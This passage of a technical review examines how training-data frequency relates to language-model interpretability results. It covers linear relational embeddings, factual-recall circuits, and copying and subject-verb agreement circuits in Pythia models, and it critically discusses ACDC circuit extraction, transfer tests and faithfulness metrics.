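A relation's average co-occurrence count had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency and 0.59 for the object's. Causality was consistently high once the average count passed a threshold:

| Model | Average co-occurrence count above which mean causality exceeded 0.9 |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
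| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

The thresholds held throughout training. Relations whose pairs were frequent enough tended to have good LREs even after 41 billion tokens, 2% of the total, so the pattern isn't just a result of the model's general improvement. Some relations below the threshold also had good LREs. Three models are too few to show that larger models need fewer examples.

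Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship in a newer test, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, which fitted LREs for 28 relations in Olmo 3 7B. LRE faithfulness ranged from 100% for countries' languages to 5% for companies' chief executives, and its rank correlation with the average co-occurrence count was 0.46. Its correlation with the object's frequency was 0.57, and with the subject's, 0.14. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which are for causality and use a different type of correlation.

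LRE faithfulness is also partly an artefact of how answers begin. On prompts about which university someone had attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and the LRE could match it without identifying a university. How readily the answer emerged from the subject's representation when the prompt was just "[subject] is known for" was a better predictor of LRE faithfulness, with a correlation of 0.74. Frequent co-occurrence may help by making the answer one of the model's main associations with the subject, but Rohweder and colleagues did not test this explanation.

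Merullo and colleagues also tried to predict training frequency from LREs. Their regression model's inputs were the quality of OLMo-7B's LREs, OLMo-7B's accuracy, and the probabilities it gave to correct answers. For relations not used in fitting, the regression predicted the object's count to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, some 30 percentage points more often than a version without the LRE measures. It also worked on GPT-J without refitting (65%, compared with 42% from probabilities and accuracy alone). But it was hardly better than guessing the average at predicting co-occurrence counts, and individual errors could be very large, so it can't replace counting in a corpus. For example, Princess Diana's true count in GPT-J's data was 27,094, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

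All these results are correlational, and common relations differ from rare ones in more than frequency. For example, capitals appear in many more contexts than most people's mothers do. To establish causation, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on data where certain pairs are common and one on data where they are rare, and compare the LREs. Merullo and colleagues say they make no causal claim because such training is expensive. Kandpal and colleagues ran a retraining experiment of this kind, but they measured accuracy rather than internal structure. Changing the counts of a random half of the pairs within one relation would be more informative than comparing capitals with mothers, because everything else about the relation would stay the same.

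### Testing factual circuits on famous pairs

Studies of the components behind factual recall often use capitals or athletes. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two attention heads in GPT-2 small that carry a country's name to the final position, where the model predicts the capital. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) uses capitals to find heads that favour either the memorised answer or a different one in the prompt. If researchers choose well-known subjects, or keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, most of the pairs they test will be common in the training data. The average score for those pairs may not hold for the relation as a whole.

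The thresholds for LREs have a similar limitation because they apply to a relation's average count. Suppose a relation covers 20 countries, and two pairs occur 15,000 times each while the other 18 occur 600 times each. The average is 2,040, above GPT-J's threshold of 2,000, although 90% of the pairs are far below it. A high average causality would not show that the LRE works for each of those 18 countries, and the threshold does not mean that each pair has to occur 2,000 times.

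Athletes pose a further problem because there are only a few sports to choose from. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examines prompts of the form "[athlete] plays the sport of" and distinguishes several types of attention head. Subject heads attend to the athlete and extract facts about them, whether or not those facts are relevant to the prompt. Relation heads attend to the words about playing a sport and promote many sports at once. For an obscure athlete, the relation heads should work as usual because the phrase is just as familiar, but the subject heads may have little to extract. The model would then still give sports higher logits than other words, but the gap between the right sport and a wrong one would shrink. The logit difference between the two sports would reveal this change, which a metric based only on the correct answer's logit could miss.

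An experiment by Rohweder and colleagues supports this division between the relation and the subject. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they combined the offset *b* from the LRE for capitals with the subject term β*Ws* from the LRE for largest cities. The combination produced the right capital for 12 countries, as many as the original LRE for capitals, while the offset alone produced none. The offset therefore seems to specify which relation the prompt is about, and the subject term to supply information about the country. Since the offset is the same for every country, any difference between common and rare countries in an LRE's output must come from the subject term.

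### Facts that a model may retrieve by another route

The same experiment provides a rare comparison of common and less common subjects within one relation. Olmo 3 7B named the capitals of all 22 countries correctly. The LRE gave the correct capital for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues had added, which are rarer in text. The numbers for largest cities were the same. In some of the errors, the LRE gave a more famous city with a connection to the country, such as Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco.

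The model may use a different route for the rarer countries, but the evidence is weak. If the two groups did not differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 8% of the time. The researchers had also chosen β partly using results from seven of the 22 countries.

Two relations show a similar mismatch between what a model can answer correctly and what an LRE captures. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when the prompt included five solved examples, but the LRE's causality was only 44%. On average, a star and its constellation appeared together just 21 times in the training data. GPT-J named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% faithfulness for that relation. They concluded that the model uses a more complicated, non-linear process.

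A poor LRE doesn't prove that the model has a separate mechanism for rare facts. The model might apply the same non-linear function to all subjects, but the rare ones might be too far from the examples used to fit the LRE, like *s* = 4 in the earlier calculation. The result also depends on the method. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested for linear structure without the Jacobian approximation and found that this structure varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the relation.

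The model may sometimes represent the wrong subject. For the actor Barry Sobel, the associations that Rohweder and colleagues extracted from Olmo 3 7B included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel better. This is more likely to happen with obscure people, who may share a surname with someone better known. The model would then have misidentified the person, though the error would look like a failure to recall a fact.

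If the model has identified the subject correctly, these tests help distinguish the remaining possibilities:

| Possibility | Plain question | Question with context from the source | Fixed circuit on the plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is missing | Model fails | Model fails | No successful recall to explain |
| The model has stored the fact but cannot recall it | Model fails | Model succeeds | No successful recall to explain |
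| The model uses the usual route, but more weakly | Model succeeds | Model succeeds | Recovers about the same share of a smaller logit difference |
| The model uses another route | Model succeeds | Model succeeds | Recovers a much smaller share |

Only the last possibility would mean that the circuit does not fully explain successful recall. A drop in the full model's accuracy on rare facts cannot establish that possibility, because the first two produce the same drop.

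*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found a large difference in how strongly attention heads in Gemma 2 2B, including two that extract facts about the subject, attend to known and unknown entities. When the researchers manipulated internal features that signal whether an entity is known, the heads' attention changed. This suggests that the model uses the same heads for both kinds of entity, but to different extents, as in the third row of the table. However, whether an entity is known is not the same as how common it is.

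*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped subjects by Wikipedia page views and examined LLaMA-3-8B's answers about them. Errors that did not draw on knowledge of the subject made up 94% of the sample for the least popular subjects and 34% for the most popular. The model's internal vectors for the subjects also had smaller norms in these errors than in correct answers. Smaller norms could mean either that the model lacks the facts or that it cannot access them, so this result does not distinguish between the first two rows.

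Models may also have a shortcut for recalling facts about popular entities, through neurons that respond to particular entities. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched the MLP blocks of Qwen2.5-7B for such neurons, using 200 popular entities from PopQA. Suppressing an entity's neurons impaired recall of facts about it, and activating a single one was often enough to make the model recall such facts. The effects were clearest for popular entities. If rare entities lack these neurons, a circuit made up of whole MLP blocks would not show the difference.

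Conversely, two circuits can look different even if the model has no separate mechanism for rare facts. According to *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), recalling a fact often requires only some of the layers, which need not be adjacent. If several sets of layers are each sufficient, a discovery method might select one for common facts and another for rare facts, even though either would work for both groups. To rule this out, a researcher would have to test each circuit on the other group's facts. The athlete circuit in Pythia 2.8B would suit this test because a researcher can count how often each athlete appears with their sport in the Pile.

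## Copying and agreement circuits compared across frequency bands

The athlete circuit has not yet been tested across frequency bands, but circuits for simpler tasks have. Makou and colleagues used prompts from several bands to extract circuits for copying a word, then ran each circuit on prompts from the other bands (cross-band transfer). They concluded that the circuits have different edges but do the same computation. Their results for individual bands also show that circuits found on common words lose accuracy on rarer ones.

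### The copying task

In the Literal Sequence Copying task, each prompt is a list of unrelated words: five source words, a target word, ten distractors, and the five source words again. If the list begins with "river cloud table green stone candle" and ends with "river cloud table green stone", the model should continue with "candle".

Transformers copy repeated sequences using induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The procedure is the same for any word. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads in earlier layers. In a text that contains "stone candle" and later repeats "stone", a previous-token head records at the position of "candle" that the word before it was "stone". At the second "stone", an induction head finds the position with that record and raises the logit of "candle".

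Induction heads develop because ordinary text repeats itself. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models on selected text and found stronger induction heads when more of the passages repeated a pair of tokens. Researchers usually identify these heads by a prefix-matching score. They repeat a random sequence of tokens and measure a head's average attention to the token that came after the current token's first occurrence. This score is also pooled across tokens, so a head could score well overall and still work less reliably for rare ones.

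According to Makou and colleagues, Niu and colleagues (2025) introduced the copying task in *Illusion or Algorithm?* and found that models copy rare tokens less accurately. Niu and colleagues estimated frequency from a token's position in the tokenizer's vocabulary, which roughly reflects frequency because byte-pair encoding adds common sequences first. Makou and colleagues used actual counts from the Pile and tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The last column of this table converts their band limits into approximate counts in the 300-billion-token corpus:

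| Band | Occurrences per million tokens | Occurrences in the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.4–1.3 | 110,000–390,000 |
| Low | 1.3–4.5 | 390,000–1.3 million |
| Medium | 4.5–15 | 1.3–4.6 million |
| High | 15–54 | 4.6–16 million |
| Very high | 54–186 | 16–56 million |

Even the "very low" words occurred more than 100,000 times, so the study provides no evidence about words that occur only a few dozen times in a model's training data.

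All 16 different words in a prompt came from the same band. The main analysis used the frequency-weighted control condition and the top four bands, which had 703 words each and were matched for length. For each model and condition, the researchers generated three separate sets of prompts and extracted a circuit from each set, which gave 75 circuits in total.

The full models copied rarer words less accurately, but the difference was large only in Pythia-70m. In the larger models, it wasn't statistically significant with three sets of prompts per band, although the low band had the lowest accuracy in every model. When accuracy is near 100%, a small difference in accuracy can also mean a large difference in error rates. Pythia-1.4b's accuracy rose from 95.9% in the low band to 99.4% in the very high band, so it made about seven times as many errors in the low band.

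### How ACDC selects edges

The researchers found the circuits with ACDC, an automated method that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with all the model's edges and works backwards from the output, testing one edge at a time:

1. Apply resample ablation to the edge. For the copying task, the corrupted prompt has five other words from the same band in place of the repeated source words.
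2. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.
3. If the increase is below a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, keep it.

With *C* for the current circuit and *C* \ *e* for the circuit without edge *e*, ACDC removes the edge if

$$\mathrm{KL}(M \,\|\, C \setminus e) - \mathrm{KL}(M \,\|\, C) < \tau$$

Makou and colleagues print the condition without the second term, but the rule must apply to the increase in KL divergence, because their finished circuits have KL divergences of 0.21 to 0.71, more than 100 times τ.

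This rule can produce different circuits from the same mechanism. Suppose either of two edges can carry the necessary information, and τ is 0.00063, the value for Pythia-1.4b. If removing the first edge increases the divergence by 0.0006, ACDC discards it and then has to keep the second. With slightly different prompts but the same mechanism, the increase might be 0.0007, so ACDC would keep the first edge and could discard the second.

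The researchers used the control condition to choose a threshold τ for each model and applied it to every band, so differences between bands can't come from differences in τ. But the control prompts consist mostly of very common words, so τ may suit common words better than rare ones.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

A circuit's score also depends on which edges the test leaves intact. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. If ACDC selected one of a head's 200 outgoing edges, the source-level test would leave all 200 intact.

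Edge-level and source-level evaluation can give very different results. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% with edge-level evaluation and about 97% with source-level evaluation. A source-level test could therefore hide a circuit's weakness on rare words, because unselected edges would make up for what the circuit lacks. Makou and colleagues used edge-level evaluation with resample ablation for their main results.

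### Different edges for rare and common words

In the four larger models, the low-band circuits were 9% to 27% larger than the very-high-band circuits. Makou and colleagues call this pattern consistent, but none of the size differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. The table also shows the circuits' overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

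| Model | Edges, low band | Edges, very high band | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 389 | 419 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160m | 1,451 | 1,331 | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410m | 3,976 | 3,296 | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1b | 967 | 847 | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2,567 | 2,024 | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands in every model. The gaps of 0.013 to 0.032 are too consistent to be chance, but they are small compared with the differences between repeated extractions. In Pythia-1.4b, the index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 across bands. Two circuits of equal size with these values share about 56% and 54% of their edges, respectively. A new set of prompts from the same band therefore changed nearly half of the edges, and switching to another band changed only slightly more.

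Edges that appeared in only one condition were especially unstable. Between 87% and 93% of them appeared in just one of the three extractions, while 57% to 82% of the edges common to all conditions appeared in all three extractions. Part of the instability in the larger models may come from the extraction procedure, since ACDC used 256 prompts for the two smallest models but 64 for Pythia-1.4b.

### Testing circuits on other bands

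To find out whether the different edges do different work, Makou and colleagues started with the core, the edges selected in all five conditions. They added the edges specific to one condition *b* and measured the gain in accuracy on prompts from that condition (Δ<sub>b</sub>) and from each other condition *b′* (Δ<sub>b→b′</sub>). Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other conditions as a share of the gain on *b* itself:

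$$\text{TE}(b) = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta_{b \to b'} \text{ over all } b' \neq b}{\Delta_b}$$

In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by an average of 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 points on the others, so transfer efficiency was 73.3 / 75.6 = 97.0%. Transfer efficiency would be near zero if the edges worked only for their own band. Its lowest value was 81.4%, in Pythia-70m. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one to three points.

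The researchers describe the added edges as those found in one condition only. But in every model, the gain on the edges' own condition equals the whole gap between the core and the complete circuit. In effect, then, transfer efficiency compares complete circuits on their own condition and on the others. It also averages over circuits from all conditions, which conceals large differences in Pythia-1.4b:

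| Circuit extracted from | Accuracy on own condition | Mean accuracy on the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low band | 79.9% | 91.3% | −11.4 points |
| Medium band | 85.9% | 89.1% | −3.2 |
| High band | 89.5% | 84.6% | +4.9 |
| Very high band | 91.9% | 77.5% | +14.4 |
| Control | 92.4% | 85.6% | +6.8 |

The mean difference is 2.3 points, the gap between 75.6 and 73.3. The large negative and positive differences mostly cancel, and errors on rare and common fillers can cancel in the same way in a pooled circuit score.

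These differences don't measure how good each circuit is, because the low-band circuit is tested on harder words in its own band and easier words in the other bands. The next table makes a fair comparison by testing circuits on the same words, grouped into "rarer" (low and medium bands) and "common" (high and very high bands). When a circuit is tested on its own group, the figure is the average of its results on its own band.

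| Model | Full model, rarer words | Full model, common words | Common-word circuits, rarer words | Common-word circuits, common words | Rarer-word circuits, rarer words | Rarer-word circuits, common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 35.1% | 58.6% | 29.3% | 48.3% | 29.6% | 43.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 94.3% | 96.5% | 86.1% | 93.7% | 90.1% | 91.8% |
| Pythia-410m | 98.5% | 99.2% | 91.7% | 96.5% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
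| Pythia-1b | 98.3% | 99.1% | 83.4% | 93.6% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 96.5% | 99.2% | 71.7% | 90.7% | 82.9% | 92.1% |

In Pythia-1.4b, the accuracy of the common-word circuits fell from 90.7% on common words to 71.7% on rarer ones, while the full model's accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 96.5%. If faithfulness is the ratio of the circuit's accuracy to the full model's, it dropped from 91% to 74%. The circuits also lost much more accuracy than the full model in the other three larger models. But in Pythia-70m, the full model deteriorated just as much as the circuits, and the ratio stayed almost the same (82% and 84%).

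For the larger models, this is direct evidence that a fixed circuit's faithfulness can depend on filler frequency. Someone who extracted a circuit from common words and tested it on other common words would overestimate how well it works on rarer ones. The effect appears even though the full model's accuracy changes little with frequency.

### Circuit size or a separate mechanism

Makou and colleagues highlight a different comparison. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from rarer words reached 92.1% on common words, but circuits from common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones, a difference of 20.4 points. About nine of those points reflect the difficulty of the test words, since the rarer-word circuits themselves scored 82.9% on rarer words. The other 11 points are the difference between the two groups of circuits on the same kind of words. (An appendix puts this asymmetry below 0.087 for all the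 larger models, which conflicts with the 20.4 points. The results for individual bands fit the larger figure.)

On common words, the rarer-word circuits were nearly as good as the common-word circuits, and slightly better in Pythia-1.4b. This suggests that the model doesn't have separate mechanisms for rare and common words, because then each group of circuits should do clearly better on its own kind of word. Instead, the common-word circuits seem to lack something that matters more for rarer words.

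The researchers attribute this to the rarer-word circuits being larger and containing most of the common-word circuits' edges, so that they also work on easier words. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In Pythia-1.4b, the rarer-word circuits are about 21% larger on average. If they contained all the common-word circuits' edges, the overlap would be about 0.83, but the average overlap between conditions was 0.366. At that overlap, a rarer-word circuit would contain about 59% of a common-word circuit's edges, and a common-word circuit would contain about 49% of a rarer-word circuit's.

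Results at different thresholds also suggest that adding edges isn't always enough to close the gap between conditions. The researchers extracted control circuits at three thresholds and divided each circuit's average accuracy on the four bands by its accuracy on control prompts. In Pythia-1.4b, this ratio rose from 0.880 with 1,197 edges to 0.935 with 2,097, then fell to 0.913 with 3,770. If size were the only cause, the largest circuit should have closed most of the gap. This evidence is weak because it comes from one circuit per threshold and the ratio averages over all four bands. A better test would compare circuits of equal size from different bands.

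Circuits for rare words might be larger because the model uses more connections to copy those words. Or the model might use the same connections, but its predictions might be less certain, so that removing any one connection changes the output more and fewer connections fall below ACDC's threshold.

The very-low band, which the researchers analysed separately, gives limited support for the general pattern. In the three largest models, but not the two smallest, circuits from this band kept more of their accuracy on the other bands than circuits from the other bands kept on this one.

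### What the circuits share

The edges shared by most conditions are stronger evidence for one mechanism. The strict core recovered between 14% (Pythia-1.4b) and 71% (Pythia-70m) of the complete circuit's accuracy. Keeping the edges selected in at least three of the five conditions instead recovered at least 99% of the remaining gap in each of the four larger models.

This result doesn't identify one circuit that works for every band. The sets of shared edges still differed between bands, with an overlap of 0.656 in Pythia-1.4b. An edge could also qualify if ACDC selected it for the high, very high and control conditions but for neither group of rarer words. But the attention heads in the strict core are the ones that copying should require. In Pythia-1.4b, the core included all 25 heads that attended strongly to the answer's earlier position. Many edges specific to one band involved heads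 that spread their attention widely or attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text.

The researchers repeated the comparison with EAP-IG, a faster method that estimates each edge's importance from gradients. EAP-IG selected largely different edges, yet its circuits were at most 4.6 points better on their own condition than on the others, and sometimes worse. In the larger models, EAP-IG circuits the same size as the ACDC circuits reached at most 15% of the full model's accuracy, too little to be informative. The researchers therefore also used circuits with 1.5 to 5 times as many edges, which reached at least half of the full model's accuracy and were 0.8 to 4.6 points better on their own condition.

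### Other ablation methods

The ACDC circuits also had a small advantage on their own condition, averaging 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. It was statistically significant in all five models. To see whether it came from resample ablation, the researchers repeated the test with zero and mean ablation:

| Model | Advantage, resample ablation | Advantage, zero ablation | Advantage, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
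| Pythia-70m | 2.3 points | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-160m | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410m | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1b | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

Makou and colleagues argue that the advantage is an artefact of resample ablation because it disappears under zero ablation. It did disappear in Pythia-160m, the only model that provides a meaningful comparison. Zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, so their circuits had almost no accuracy to gain on any band, and in Pythia-70m, adding the edges made the results worse.

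In the three largest models, the advantage was larger under mean ablation than under resample ablation, though not statistically significant. Transfer efficiency in Pythia-1.4b was only 66%. The estimates are imprecise, and the core alone had almost no accuracy under mean ablation in these models. Still, the estimates don't support the claim that the advantage is specific to resample ablation.

The main test could reliably detect an average advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, so it can rule out a large average advantage under resample ablation but not a very small one.

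### Exchanging activations between bands

Another experiment used the full model instead of extracted circuits. The researchers ran the model on a prompt from one band, replaced its internal vector at the last position with the vector from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model gave the second prompt's answer. At the layer where this worked best, the four larger models gave that answer at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

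How strongly this supports a shared mechanism depends on the layer where the vector was replaced. In Pythia-70m, 160m and 410m, the best layer was the last one. Replacing the vector there replaces everything the model uses to make its prediction, so the model must give the second prompt's answer whenever it would have answered that prompt correctly. This would happen even if each band had a completely separate mechanism. In Pythia-1b and 1.4b, two layers remained after the exchange. Those results suggest that the last two layers handle answers from different bands in the same way, but they don't show that the model found the answers in the same way.

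### When the answer appears

Frequency did affect how early the answer emerged. This was measured with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to its internal vector after each layer to show when the prediction settles. The prediction settled 78% to 90% of the way through the model for low-frequency words, compared with 61% to 72% for high-frequency words. The delay was largest in Pythia-1.4b, at about seven of its 24 layers. With a version of the logit lens calibrated for each layer, the delay in that model fell to about five layers, but rarer words still took longer in all five models.

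The extracted circuits had nearly the same timing as the full models, so extraction did not cause the delay. The actual cause is unknown. Differences in the size of the words' embeddings don't explain it, although MLP blocks in late layers contributed slightly more for rare words.

The delay might help explain why common-word circuits do worse on rarer words. If a rare word needs more processing in later layers, ACDC could discard later-layer edges that make little difference for common words. The evidence is mixed. Pythia-1.4b had the longest delay and the largest loss of accuracy, but Pythia-410m had the second-longest delay and the smallest loss among the four larger models.

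### A case with two known mechanisms

The transfer test is useful only if it can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. Makou and colleagues checked this with the small transformers that either copied from the prompt or recalled a memorised mapping, depending on a cue. The ten models differed only in random seed. Seven learned both rules, and in six, ablating the attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not recall, while ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse.

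ACDC found clearly different circuits for the two rules. Their overlap was 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone, whereas repeated extractions for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.056, so adding the edges for one rule slightly reduced accuracy on the other. Transfer efficiency between the frequency bands was 81% to 97%.

This rules out the simplest version of the two-mechanism account, in which the model copies common words from the prompt and uses an entirely different mechanism for rare ones. It doesn't show that the test would detect a partial difference, such as a few additional components that help with rare words. With such a difference, circuits for rarer words would work well on common words, but circuits for common words would work poorly on rarer ones, as in Pythia-1.4b.

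### Agreement between subject and verb

The second task was subject-verb agreement. After "The curtains near the scaffold", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. In the band-specific conditions, both nouns came from the same frequency band. The corrupted prompt changed the subject from plural to singular or vice versa. The main comparison used 117 pairs of singular and plural nouns in each of the low, medium and high bands, matched for length.

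The agreement circuits also transferred well between frequency bands, with efficiencies of 94% to 99%. They were 0.2 to 1.9 points more accurate on their own band than on the others, but the difference was significant only in Pythia-410m. The edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. Unlike the copying circuits, agreement circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as those from the same band, so frequency had little effect on which edges ACDC selected.

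The asymmetry between rare and common words in the copying task did not carry over to agreement. In four of the five models, circuits from common nouns did better on rarer nouns than circuits from rarer nouns did on common ones, by 1.9 to 10.2 points. Only Pythia-70m showed the same direction as in copying, by 3.7 points. Low-band circuits weren't consistently larger either. In Pythia-160m, they averaged 92 edges, compared with 109 for the high band. Makou and colleagues take this as support for their view that the asymmetry in copying comes from circuit size.

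The reversal shows at least that a circuit found using rare words isn't always the safer choice. But the two tasks aren't directly comparable, because the rare word is also the answer in the copying task but not in the agreement task. The noun bands are also imprecise, because the researchers assigned each singular-plural pair by the frequency of its singular form, and the plural was typically about one band rarer.

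### What single-token prompts can miss

All the evidence comes from one family of models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits are defined by connections between whole components, so they would not show differences between neurons or features inside a shared component. ACDC also keeps or removes an edge at every position in the prompt. If the model used the same edge at different positions for rare and common words, a transferred circuit would include it at both, and the bands would look more interchangeable than they are. The researchers looked for such differences by estimating each shared edge's importance at the five repeated words. The patterns were slightly less similar between bands than within a band, with similarity scores differing by only 0.002 to 0.006.

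*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that models have two ways of copying text, a distinction that tests limited to single-token words can miss. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even if the tokenizer splits it into several pieces. When a model is about to copy "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing", a token head attends to "w", the next piece to be copied. A concept head attends to "wing", where the model has information about the complete word.

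Feucht and colleagues identified the heads by running four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on prompts in which a sequence occurred twice. They copied one head's activation into a run on a prompt without the earlier occurrence. Token heads were those that most increased the probability of the next token in a random sequence. Concept heads were those that most increased the probability of a name's second token before the model had produced the first, which suggests that these heads carried information about the whole name.

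They then replaced the activations of the highest-scoring heads with averages. Without its main token heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy random tokens, but it could still copy lists of English words. It sometimes paraphrased sentences it was asked to copy. Without its main concept heads, it did worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy text word for word. Results were similar in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b. The effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, the model most closely related to those in the frequency study.

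The separation was weaker but still visible when every word was a single token. Makou and colleagues' prompts therefore don't rule out the concept route, but they can't show how a model copies a word split into several tokens. This matters for frequency because tokenizers tend to split rare words. A model might process a common multi-token word as a unit and copy it by either route, but have to copy an unfamiliar one token by token.

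If so, the full model could copy both familiar and unfamiliar words correctly while relying on different heads for each. Llama-2-7b still copied lists of English words well after losing either group of heads, so accuracy alone would not show which route it used. A circuit extracted from familiar words might include only concept heads and fail on unfamiliar ones. Feucht and colleagues did not sort words by frequency, so it is still unknown whether the balance between the routes changes in this way.

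## Designing a test that isolates frequency

Comparing a circuit's scores on rare and common fillers isolates the effect of frequency only if the two sets of prompts are otherwise alike. Circuit scores also change with the wording of the template, the order of the names, the size of the circuit and the sample of prompts. Some of these effects are as large as the frequency effect in the copying task.

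### What else changes a circuit's score

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how well circuits survive changes to the prompts. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, including IOI, and used EAP-IG to extract a circuit from 600 prompts per variant. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. Faithfulness was a ratio with a baseline subtracted:

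$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is an empty circuit, in which every activation comes from the corrupted prompt. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than this baseline.

In GPT-2 small, a circuit found using BABA prompts scored 0.85 on other BABA prompts but 0.55 on ABBA prompts, which contain the same words with the names in a different order.

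To decide which differences were too large to be due to chance, Rai and colleagues estimated a noise floor for each variant. They drew two random samples with replacement from its 200 test prompts, scored the same circuit on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the difference that only 5% of these comparisons exceeded. The floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points, with a median of 5.6. They discarded one further variant, whose floor was about 122 points, because the full model's logit difference was almost the same as the baseline's.

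They then compared 136 pairs of variants. A circuit failed to transfer if its score on the other variant was lower than that of the other variant's own circuit by more than the noise floor. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in seven. The noise floors hold the circuit fixed, so they don't include how much a score changes when researchers extract the circuit again from new prompts.

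Three of the seven failures came from replacing the names in IOI prompts with letters. In the letter prompts, Person X and Person Y go to the store, and the last words are "Person X gave a drink to Person". In all three models, circuits found with one kind of filler failed on the other. On letter prompts in GPT-2 small, the circuit found with names scored 56%, compared with 83% for the circuit found with letters. On name prompts, the letter circuit scored 60%, compared with 73% for the name circuit. The full model was 99.8% accurate on the letter prompts, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. But the letter prompts also add the word "Person", so the failure may not be due to the fillers alone.

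The test also needs to control for templates, because the circuit found can depend on the template. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common. Wu and colleagues also found different circuits for different templates in IOI and the greater-than task, and in Pythia-160M. They report that Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) observed the same dependence with another discovery method and proposed looking for one circuit per template instead of one per task. If rare names occurred mostly in one group of templates, a researcher could mistake a template's circuit for a rare-name circuit.

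### Weak responses and misleading ratios

A circuit can also score badly on a prompt because the full model responds weakly to it. For one agreement prompt, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit with 31 edges missed perfect faithfulness by 0.267, while a much larger circuit missed it by about 80. They attribute such extreme scores to division by a tiny full-model effect, not to missing edges. When the gap between the circuit and the full model was measured in probability instead of as a ratio, it tended to be smaller on prompts with weak responses.

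They also found a subtler effect, which they call selective contribution scaling. When the model's response is weak, the most important edges contribute much less than usual, but the many minor edges contribute almost as much. A circuit of fixed size keeps the important edges and omits the minor ones, so it captures a smaller share of the total. For example, if the circuit's edges contribute 3.6 logits on a common-name prompt and the omitted edges contribute 0.4, the circuit's faithfulness is 90%. If those contributions are 1.2 and 0.3 on a rare-name prompt, faithfulness falls to 80%, even though the edges have the same functions on both prompts.

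In the earlier example of a mechanism at half strength, the ratio stayed at 90%, but in a real model it may fall somewhat even if rare names use the same mechanism. A researcher therefore needs to know how much of the drop in faithfulness remains after accounting for the strength of the model's response.

The opposite error is also possible. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small's IOI circuit on prompts in which both names repeat, where the rule of removing any repeated name should fail. The DoubleIO variant adds one sentence that mentions the answer again, such as "Mary was happy", before John gives the drink, and the TripleIO variant adds two. Each row of the table uses 200 prompts.

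| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |
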